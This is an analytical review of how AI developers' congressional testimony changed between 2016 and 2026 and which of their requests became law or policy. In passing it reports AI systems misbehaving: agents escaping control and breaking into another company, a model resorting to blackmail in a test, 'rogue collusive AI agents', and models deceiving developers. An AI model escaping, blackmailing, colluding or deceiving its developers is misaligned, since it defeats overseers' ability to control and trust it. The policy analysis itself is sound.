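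Altman and Brockman proposed to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers can forecast this score fairly well from the computing power they plan to use. That would help with a weakness in Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, which is that a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. But perplexity is weak evidence of whether people can control a model. Altman and Brockman seem to recognize this, because they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

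The essay resembles what OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer had told the New York City Council eight weeks earlier, that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep control. Like Dwyer, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman's 2023 licensing proposal had answered the last two questions.

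OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and the two men argued that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind. In 2025, Altman had used competition as a reason to avoid strict rules, but he now used it as a reason for every developer to accept the same ones.

### How the pairs compare

Each row pairs a statement with testimony from the same company, or from its industry body in the case of the briefings.

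| Outside hearings | Testimony | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the EU's AI Act, 2022–2023 | Altman, May 2023 | Differ in emphasis |
| Insight Forum, Sept. 2023 | Smith, Sept. 2023 | Agree, in general terms |
| OpenAI on SB 1047, Aug. 2024 | Altman, May 2025 | Agree |
| Anthropic on SB 1047, Aug. 2024 | Amodei, July 2023 | Differ in emphasis |
| Meta on SB 1047, Aug. 2024 | Meta in Ottawa, Feb. 2024 | Agree |
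| OpenAI on SB 53, Aug. 2025 | Altman, May 2025 | Agree |
| OpenAI to the White House, Mar. 2025 | Altman, May 2025 | Agree |
| Anthropic to the White House, Mar. 2025 | Clark, June 2025 | Agree |
| Classified briefings, Apr. 2026 | Meserole, June 2026 | Unknown |
| Altman on approvals, June 2026 | Altman, May 2025 | Agree |
| Amodei on binding tests, June 2026 | Graham, Dec. 2025 | Conflict |
| Hassabis on a standards body, July 2026 | Joyce, June 2026 | Differ in emphasis |
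| Altman on pacing, Sept. 2026 | Altman, May 2025 | Conflict |
| Altman and Brockman, Nov. 2026 | Dwyer, Oct. 2026 | Agree |

The table pairs Anthropic's SB 1047 letter with Amodei's testimony because Amodei signed the letter, although Clark's testimony was slightly closer in time. A stricter reader could call that pair a conflict because Anthropic asked for narrower enforcement. Altman's June 2026 message would also count as a conflict if the table compared it with his 2023 testimony.

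## Studies of the hearings and explanations of the change

AI developers changed what they told legislators several times between 2016 and 2026, and they seldom said why. Researchers have written a lot about the industry's influence on policy but very little about its testimony. Nobody seems to have published a coded study of AI hearings across the whole decade, and the closest study covers two years.

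### Six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Richard Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft testified at the first, second and third hearings, respectively. The other three covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former insiders. In all, 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony.

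She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, such as industry, academia or government. Then she coded the testimony by statement, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes. She found three understandings of AI that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits, most of which don't exist yet. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.
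- AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle".
- American companies build AI that carries American values, so the country should regulate them lightly. She calls this AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting a "Chinese model".

She argues that these ideas make strict rules look ungrateful, futile or un-American, and draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and heavy energy use. She also points out that witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that regulation would stall it. The witnesses could reply that AI as a whole is unstoppable but one country's lead is fragile, which is roughly what Altman told senators in 2025.

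### Whether senators repeated the industry

Her best evidence that senators picked up the industry's language comes from statements about cancer and climate change. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help with both, but that its current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

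In some of her other examples, the senator spoke first. Cory Booker told the May hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", four months before Dally used the same image. Chris Coons worried in May about AI that reinforced Chinese Communist values, long before Gupta testified. Leach also dates Dally's remark about America's lead to the May hearing, where he wasn't a witness. Senators and executives may have picked up the same phrases from the news, or from each other in private, so the similar wording in the transcripts doesn't show who used it first.

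She also reads too much into Blumenthal's remark that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, taking it to mean that he was unwilling to consider slowing the technology or limiting the companies' power. He didn't expect anyone to stop AI, but he still wanted to control it. He was complaining about a gold rush with no rules, and within two months he and Josh Hawley had published a plan to license developers.

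She writes that ten of the sixteen participants represented industry, but her appendix lists 21 participants. It classes eight as industry alone. The count reaches ten with Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she labels as both academics and industry. Both wanted the companies strictly regulated. Ten of 21 is less than half, which hardly supports her statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Only Altman, Amodei and Smith spoke for frontier developers.

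Her theory also shaped what she found, because she looked for the kinds of shared beliefs it describes. She drew on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that power can work by shaping what people believe is in their interest, and on Langdon Winner, who studied how ideas about progress protect new technologies from criticism. She gives examples but no counts, so readers can't tell how often senators resisted these beliefs. Her three categories also have no obvious place for Altman's licensing plan or Amodei's warning about biological weapons. Finally, she assumes that AI will never live up to the industry's promises, an assumption that has become much harder to believe.

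All six hearings had the same chair, and Democrats held the Senate throughout. Her study therefore can't show how testimony changes under a different chair or majority, and it covers only two years, which is too short a period to show change over a decade.

### The privacy hearings

Technology companies' testimony about privacy had followed a similar pattern. In his 2021 book *Industry Unbound*, which Leach quotes, the law professor Ari Waldman wrote that executives testified at more than 15 Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 and described privacy as a matter of personal control "every time". On that view, a company respects privacy if it lets users choose what to disclose, however much it then collects. Waldman also found that the Federal Trade Commission's guidance often deferred to the industry's practices.

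The Senate Commerce Committee's choice of witnesses made it easy for companies to argue for federal rules over state laws. In September 2018, it heard from AT&T, Apple, Amazon, Charter, Google and Twitter, but from no one representing consumers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2018). All six companies supported a federal law to override California's privacy act. In May 2025, the committee heard about AI from four technology executives. Two of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft, preferred a single national approach over separate state laws.

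The companies met some opposition on privacy. Project DISCO, an industry association's blog, reports that the law professor Woodrow Hartzog told the committee that privacy was also about dignity, autonomy and trust. He returned to the Senate in 2023 and called the AI companies' agenda "half measures". EFF still compared the later privacy panels to foxes guarding a henhouse, and after the outcry the committee's chair promised to invite consumer groups.

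The executives Waldman studied kept to one message for five years, whereas AI developers changed theirs. His finding is therefore a better precedent for the developers' repeated requests for measurement than for their change of message. Like giving people control over their data, measurement sounded responsible and required little of the companies.

### Industry's weight in the states

Companies also help inform state governments. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied reports by AI committees in 18 states. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The reports generally discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and the sections on agriculture mentioned no risks.

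None of the 18 reports raised the possibility of AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, while about half of the research documents that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison did. This is some evidence against the view that the industry always promotes talk of catastrophe to distract from present harms, because these committees heard a lot from industry and wrote a lot about bias. But the researchers didn't test whether states that consulted more companies left out more risks.

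### Measuring change over time

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, measured change more directly, though not in testimony. He scored 14 essays, posts and book chapters published by seven AI executives and investors between 2017 and 2025. In each text he counted the sentences where the writer expressed faith in technology as the answer to social problems and those where the writer questioned it or admitted risks. He adjusted the counts for length, gave some kinds of sentence double weight, and subtracted the critical total from the favorable one.

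Five of the seven authors became more favorable. Google's Sundar Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favorable in 2025, and Altman moved sharply in the same direction within 2024. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author mentioned a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a solution.

The scoring adds two points for proposing a technical remedy and subtracts only one for admitting a risk, so an executive who warns of a danger and suggests a technical fix is classed as a believer in technology. Two texts per author are also too few to establish a trend, and Pérez-Urbina cautions that an author may have written them for different audiences.

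The hearings would be a better source for researchers. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 32,697 records of congressional committee hearings from 1997 to 2024, which would cover the first eight years of developers' testimony. *C-QUERI* (2025) would be even more useful because it pairs members' questions with witnesses' answers, but its data end before the 2023 hearings.

### The argument about regulatory capture

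When Altman asked for licenses in 2023, Marcus warned that regulatory capture could keep out smaller companies. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues defined the term more broadly than is usual in debates about AI, so that it also covers companies lobbying to weaken rules. But under their definition, capture occurs only when industry influence on policymakers results in a policy that harms the public interest. Testimony alone can't meet that definition, because a company may argue for a self-serving rule and fail to get it, or get one that also benefits the public.

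One study drew on 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Most did not think that US AI policy had been captured so far, and mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Later events have mostly supported the majority's view, since OpenAI and Microsoft were asking for lighter federal rules a year later.

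The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other kind of influence. Agenda-setting means getting policymakers to think about some problems and not others, and a hearing is a good place to do it.

Opponents of regulation also cite regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know little about AI will turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests, so hasty rules may leave the public worse off. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts part of this, arguing that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It still opposes a central regulator, because teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens could also capture it.

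This is a fair warning about how to design an agency but a weak argument for having no rules, because a government that lacks expertise can be talked out of regulating just as easily. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of seeking regulatory capture when the accusation suits them.

Under the broader definition, self-interest can explain any position a company takes, which makes it impossible to test. A company that asks for licensing may want to shut out rivals, and one that opposes it may want to be left alone. To test the explanation, researchers would have to work out from a company's business what it should want before looking at the position it took.

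### Three explanations

One explanation is that developers were responding to new evidence, since they see what their models can do before anyone else does. Over two years, Anthropic's team watched models go from failing most basic hacking tasks to winning some competitions, so it is not surprising that the company's testimony changed. Evidence can also make people less worried. By 2025, Altman could reasonably have concluded that two years of releases had gone better than he feared, or that European rules had cost more than he expected.

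One explanation is that witnesses adapted to their audience. They testify by invitation, on a subject someone else has chosen, and they want legislators' help, so it is sensible, and not dishonest, to describe a problem in terms legislators care about. Legislators' concerns had also changed. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) reports that competition with China was the dominant concern about AI in Congress by mid-2025, whereas two years earlier the debate had been "far more fear-based".

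The choice of other witnesses also matters. Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* found that academics made up a larger share of witnesses at congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021 when an issue was new. AI hearings loosely fit this pattern. Altman testified beside Marcus in 2023 and among fellow executives in 2025, when no other witness was likely to point out that he hadn't answered a question.

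Public opinion is a less likely cause. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI in general but has no special role in directing their attention to AI ethics.

**Commercial advantage.** Jack Clark illustrated this explanation in 2019, when he told a House committee that he could be blunt because OpenAI had no commercial products for regulation to hurt. By 2025, the company had hundreds of millions of users, and its partners were committed to a $500 billion building project. Its executives' duty to investors, as well as their opinions about risk, could then influence what they told legislators.

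Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | Timing | Differences between companies | Answers under questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Testimony changes after test results or incidents, whoever is chair | Companies with similar results move the same way | Witnesses can say what changed their minds |
| Audience | Testimony changes with the committee, chair or party in power | Companies sound alike before the same committee | Missing risks return when a member asks, and answers suit the questioner |
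| Commercial advantage | Testimony changes when a company's products, investments or legal duties do | Companies differ according to what they sell, even before the same committee | Witnesses accept principles but avoid specific costs |

### Timing

The explanation that developers were responding to new evidence is strongest for 2026. In June, Altman urged Congress to reject required approvals. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, and in September Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. The president and the majorities in Congress stayed the same throughout, so a change in party control can't account for Altman's shift.

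The same explanation fits Altman's earlier change poorly. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. Eight months later, Altman did not mention biological weapons in his Senate testimony, although he had mentioned them in 2023, when the evidence was weaker.

Ted Cruz chaired the hearings at which OpenAI testified in 2016 and 2025, which allows a rough test of the audience explanation. Greg Brockman in 2016 and Altman in 2025 both concentrated on keeping America's lead and said very little about what could go wrong. Between those hearings, Brockman told a House committee a great deal about AGI's dangers and warned against a race. The chair of that hearing was also a Republican, which suggests that the committee and its chair mattered more than the party. Clark's two statements of June 2019, written 13 days apart for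 different committees, had no main topic in common.

But OpenAI turned against strict rules before the change of government. It opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, when Democrats controlled the White House, the U.S. Senate and California's government. The commercial explanation fits better here, because the bill was close to becoming law and would have imposed real duties. OpenAI had also sought lighter European rules in 2022. Altman may therefore have changed less than the two Senate hearings suggest. His 2023 request for licensing may have been the exception, made to senators who regretted not regulating social media.

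That request is also the hardest fact to explain by commercial motives alone. OpenAI had products to sell by then, yet it asked for stricter regulation than it ever had as a nonprofit. Altman wanted to exempt most smaller rivals, which weakens the explanation that OpenAI was trying to shut them out. That explanation also fits poorly with the company's position two years later, when it had even more to protect but wanted lighter regulation.

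### Differences between companies

The 2023 hearings are the clearest evidence for commercial motives. Five companies testified to the same subcommittee within four months, and their proposals differed in ways that suited their businesses. IBM, which sold AI to other businesses, wanted Congress to regulate uses rather than models. Nvidia, which sold the chips, doubted that controlling any one part of the technology would work. If the companies had been responding mainly to their audience, their proposals should have been more alike. Some of the differences might be explained by the evidence each company had, since Nvidia did not run the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic did.

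In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing powerful models, but Anthropic's Clark warned of biological weapons and misalignment and OpenAI's Altman did not. Their different audiences could explain this, but Clark's committee existed to investigate the Chinese Communist Party, and he had no need to tell it that Anthropic's own model had resorted to blackmail in a test. The simpler reading is that he thought the result was important, rather than that he was being candid to help Anthropic's brand. The latter kind of argument can make any statement look self-interested.

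### Answers under questioning

When Brian Schatz asked about self-regulation in 2025, Altman said he had "learned more about how the world works" but cited no evidence. Amodei, explaining in 2026 why he now wanted binding rules, wrote that the risks were "clearly here", and Clark and Logan Graham told the House about test results and an actual attack. Evidence therefore explains Anthropic's change better than OpenAI's, at least until the escapes.

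Several witnesses seem to have adapted their answers to whoever was asking. Altman returned to four of the risks missing from his 2025 statement as soon as senators raised them. IBM's Christina Montgomery told Lindsey Graham that she didn't think AI needed its own agency, then told Booker she could "absolutely" imagine a need for one. Clark saw no tradeoff between safety and speed when a Republican worried about losing the race, but described one when a Democrat asked about mandatory checks. Live questioning makes people inconsistent regardless of who is asking, so no single example is strong evidence of adaptation.

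Witnesses were usually vaguest where a clear answer could have cost their companies money. In London, representatives of Google, Microsoft and Meta avoided saying who should pay when a model causes harm. Smith would not commit to a higher minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot. This fits the commercial explanation, but lawyers would tell any company that might be sued to be careful about liability, whatever it believed.

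### Cases with more than one explanation

The cybersecurity hearings fit all three explanations. New evidence, an interested committee and developers with products to sell were all present at once, so the transcripts can't show which mattered most.

Anthropic's campaign for chip controls also has several possible explanations. The company had evidence that Chinese labs were short of computing power, it made its case to committees concerned with foreign rivals, and it would have gained from weaker competitors and more available chips. But it first called for controls in 2023, when speaking to a subcommittee with no particular interest in China, so the audience can't fully explain the campaign.

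Altman's 2025 testimony fits both the audience and commercial explanations, because Cruz wanted to hear that prior approval would be a disaster and OpenAI wanted to build quickly. The California letter favors the commercial explanation, since OpenAI had also opposed strict rules there, when addressing Democrats.

The calls to slow down in autumn 2026 followed real incidents, but critics had reason to see them as a bid for regulatory capture, because a shared limit would also hold back competitors. However, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei warned that AI agents might take over the internet, a warning unlikely to reassure investors.

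## What became of the proposals in law and policy

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that licenses AI developers, requires them to test their models or overrides state AI laws, although companies had asked for each at some point. Presidents did more by executive order, but one important order lasted less than 15 months. States passed the main American statutes on frontier models.

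### A test for influence

A policy can resemble a company's testimony without being influenced by it. Officials may have had the idea first, or they and the company may have taken it from the same researcher. A fair test of influence is whether the company asked before officials acted, the policy's text matches the request, and no other source explains the policy better. The last condition usually decides the matter, because legislators tend to hold hearings on subjects that officials are already working on.

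Comparing what companies told legislators with the policies that followed does not fully show the companies' influence. Companies make the same requests in private, so a policy may have passed more because of a meeting than a hearing. When companies help stop a bill, there is no new law to compare with what they said.

Occasionally a bill's sponsor says what prompted it. The office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, some of them chief executives. The signers wanted the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. This is about the strongest evidence of influence that public documents provide, but it concerns a petition rather than testimony. None of the six requests below has evidence that direct.

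| Request | In testimony | Outcome by December 2026 | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal measurement of AI | OpenAI, Nov. 2016 | CAISI tests models, with developers' cooperation | A White House report published seven weeks earlier |
| Licensing | OpenAI, May 2023 | Not enacted, but officials held back some models in 2026 | Officials acted alone, after OpenAI had changed its mind |
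| Testing and audits | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 | Mostly voluntary; White House deadline for hiring auditors | White House talks in 2023; the escapes of July 2026 |
| Preemption and light regulation | OpenAI and Microsoft, May 2025 | Moratorium failed; newest bills keep stronger state laws | Republicans already wanted it |
| Chip export controls | Anthropic, June 2025 | Loosened in July and December 2025 | Nvidia's lobbying and trade with China |
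| Transparency | Anthropic, June 2025 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | California's expert group |

### Measurement

Greg Brockman's 2016 request that government track the progress of AI came too late to have prompted the White House's recommendation to do so. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report published that October, had already recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor AI milestones and that companies keep the government informed. Brockman supported this plan and proposed that companies meet the same subcommittee, but the administration had less than two months left in office.

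Congress gave NIST, the federal standards agency, the job of setting AI standards in a law enacted at the start of 2021. Jack Clark had suggested NIST to a House subcommittee in 2018, but the agency had tested technologies such as face recognition for years and was a likely choice without his recommendation. Congress also directed NIST to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. The guide helps organizations manage the risks of their own systems, but it gives officials no measure of how fast the field is moving, which is what Brockman and Clark most wanted to know.

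The Biden administration came closer to what OpenAI had proposed in November 2023, when it announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models. Britain was setting up a similar body that same week, and ChatGPT had been out for nearly a year. Both explain the decision better than OpenAI's old testimony does. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and put more emphasis on national security and competition.

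Clark has a better claim to have influenced what CAISI did next. That month he asked a House committee to have CAISI test models and show officials how far behind the Chinese ones were. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that closely matched his request, finding that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in both performance and security. But DeepSeek had alarmed officials in Washington since January, and in July President Trump had used his AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to study Chinese models. In March, during the White House consultation on the plan, Anthropic had also asked for government testing. If the company did influence the plan, the consultation was probably more important than the hearing.

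Anthropic also wanted a permanent legal basis for CAISI. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, followed it in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which gave the main powers to a new under secretary of commerce. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

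### Licensing

Sam Altman's 2023 request for licensing may have influenced one document, the outline for a law that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published four months later. The outline resembled his request, but Lindsey Graham and Gary Marcus had made similar suggestions at the hearing where he made it. His support still helped Blumenthal and Hawley, because they could say that the industry's best-known company agreed with them.

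Congress did not enact the outline. In September 2025 the same two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill to create a federal testing program. Its stated purpose was to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for future oversight.

Something like licensing began in June 2026 anyway. President Trump's executive order of June 2 described government access to models before release as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis that October described the result as a licensing system in practice.

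The government's approach only slightly resembles Altman's proposal. The agency he proposed would have applied written standards, which companies could prepare for or use to challenge a bad decision. In June 2026, officials instead applied an export control law. Nobody can compare the details of the administration's framework with any company's testimony because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. Altman had also abandoned his 2023 position before the government moved toward it.

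Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that this would in effect formalize the administration's existing approach.

Senator Schiff had explained his thinking that September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that he was glad "the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation" and that he had spent four years learning from companies, researchers and other experts, so he gives the industry some credit for the general push. But the escapes explain his bill better than the industry's push does, because he also wrote about researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and the companies were not asking for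 licenses that autumn.

### Testing and audits

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing. The promises probably grew out of talks in May between Vice President Kamala Harris, Altman, Dario Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Altman asked senators for independent audits 12 days after those talks, and Amodei first testified four days after the companies signed.

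President Biden went further on October 30, 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Altman had told Jon Ossoff in May that computing power was the easiest basis for such a threshold. But the order only required companies to report test results, whereas Amodei wanted to keep models that failed off the market.

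President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. OpenAI and Microsoft asked the Senate for light regulation in May 2025, so their testimony could not have caused the repeal.

The executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations appears in both California's law and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July. The order evidently influenced later law even though a new president cancelled it on his first day.

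Audits made more progress in late 2026. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and colleagues reported that by early December the group had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

The deadline roughly matches part of Altman's 2023 plan, so he could claim some influence. But more than three years passed with little action, and then AI agents broke into other companies. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". Its letter, posted by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. The groups also wrote that voluntary arrangements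 reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", which fairly describes most federal testing since 2023.

California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026). Rules on development could cover the kind of internal testing during which the July escapes happened.

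### Preemption

Altman and Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Senate on May 8, 2025, that they wanted one national approach to AI. Within days, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, too soon for the hearing to have been the cause. The companies helped make the case for a moratorium, and OpenAI had asked the White House for something similar in March, but Republicans didn't need them to think of it. Ted Cruz, who asked the two men about a "learning period" for AI, already supported the idea, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, had proposed one under that name in 2024.

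The moratorium failed that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) links the vote with a series of new AI regulation proposals from members of both parties. Judging by the margin, the companies' support counted for little once governors, state legislators and child safety groups had objected.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. But an executive order can't cancel a state law, and California's new rules for frontier developers took effect on January 1, 2026, as planned.

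Members of Congress then repeatedly narrowed the proposal to preempt state laws. The June 2026 House draft proposed a three-year preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which was narrower, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risks, but left them free to protect children and regulate how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the act's targets. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower version and credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the changes, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

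Even that was too much for many Democrats. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs said they disliked the bill because of its preemption, Hashim and Irwin reported. Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under that draft, companies would have got the single set of rules they wanted only by accepting the approvals that Altman opposed.

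In November, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. None of the three main bills under consideration in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Federal policy had moved directly against what OpenAI and Microsoft requested in 2025, and the election is the obvious reason. The dispute over preemption isn't over, because any bill will need some Republican votes. Thierer said in October that there would be "no compromise" on national rules unless Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, got serious about preemption.

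### Export controls

Anthropic asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but the Trump administration eventually loosened them. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped most sales. On June 25, Clark urged a House committee to keep the controls strong, and in July the administration said it would let H20 sales resume. On December 2, Tarun Chhabra asked senators to keep the more powerful H200 out of China. Six days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it there if the government received 25% of the revenue.

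Nvidia's lobbying best explains why the Trump administration allowed chip sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued to Trump in person that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and the administration also wanted a trade deal. Anthropic's testimony may have encouraged members of Congress who opposed the sales, but those members couldn't stop them.

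The earlier chip controls don't show much influence from AI developers either. The United States first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, nine months before Amodei asked senators to secure the supply chain. It tightened the rules three months after he testified, but mainly to close a loophole that Nvidia had used by designing slightly weaker chips for China.

At the May 2025 hearing, Smith asked the government to drop the Biden administration's caps on chip sales to many countries. The Commerce Department had announced the day before that it would rescind the whole rule that set the caps, and it did so five days after the hearing. Microsoft had been campaigning against the caps since February, so it may have helped bring about the decision. Smith also wanted to keep the rule's security standards for data centers, but the department withdrew those too.

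Congress took up chips again in December 2026, when members of both parties questioned Huang about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. If lawmakers now tighten the chip controls, anger at Nvidia will be a better explanation than Anthropic's statements.

### Transparency

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, three months after Clark told the House that the country might need a federal transparency framework. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, with changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

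In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach on June 17, 2025, eight days before Clark testified. The California State Senate describes that summer's version of SB 53 as drawing on the group's recommendations, so Clark's testimony was not its source. That version gave companies 15 days to report critical incidents and protected employees who revealed evidence of serious risk. Helen Toner and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, had asked the U.S. Senate for similar disclosures and protections in 2024.

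Companies influenced these laws mostly through their own practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 made them mandatory, and Anthropic had argued in October 2024 that governments should require them. This is probably the decade's clearest case of developers shaping a statute. It also explains why several of them could accept the law. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

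State law then shaped federal bills. LawAI notes that the June 2026 House draft had transparency and incident reporting requirements similar to those in SB 53 and RAISE. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists some differences. The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and did not require a catastrophe to come from a single incident. It also did not count a model deceiving its developer as a reportable incident. By July the FRONTIER Act had moved toward the state laws on all three points.

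The bill's passage on deception most likely came from the states. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the bill, connected it to OpenAI's escape that week, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, and the escape gave the sponsors a good argument. But Trahan's summary of the bill, dated July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the escape, already included the passage.

### Ideas from elsewhere

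Legislators have also pursued ideas that companies never requested or had tried to avoid, mainly liability. Hawley proposed a right to sue at Altman's first hearing. In September 2025 he and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). A year later, Trahan published another liability bill.

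On deepfakes, Congress has focused mostly on the victims of sexual images. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the Senate passed a bill in January 2026 that would let these victims sue, while a bill against deceptive AI media in federal elections had not moved past introduction by August. Altman had called manipulation of voters one of his greatest concerns in 2023, but his warning led to very little action in Congress.

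It is harder to say whether the AI Kill Switch Act came from the developers' proposals. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Smith had proposed safety brakes in 2023, but only for AI that runs critical infrastructure. Moran also had his own reasons for concern, and had asked Clark in 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

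A bill by Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban superintelligence would go much further. It would require permits for work on advanced AI, issued by a new cabinet department with full access to developers' data centers. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The agency Altman proposed in 2023 would also have licensed development, but he expected to keep building AI under it.

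### The three bills of December 2026

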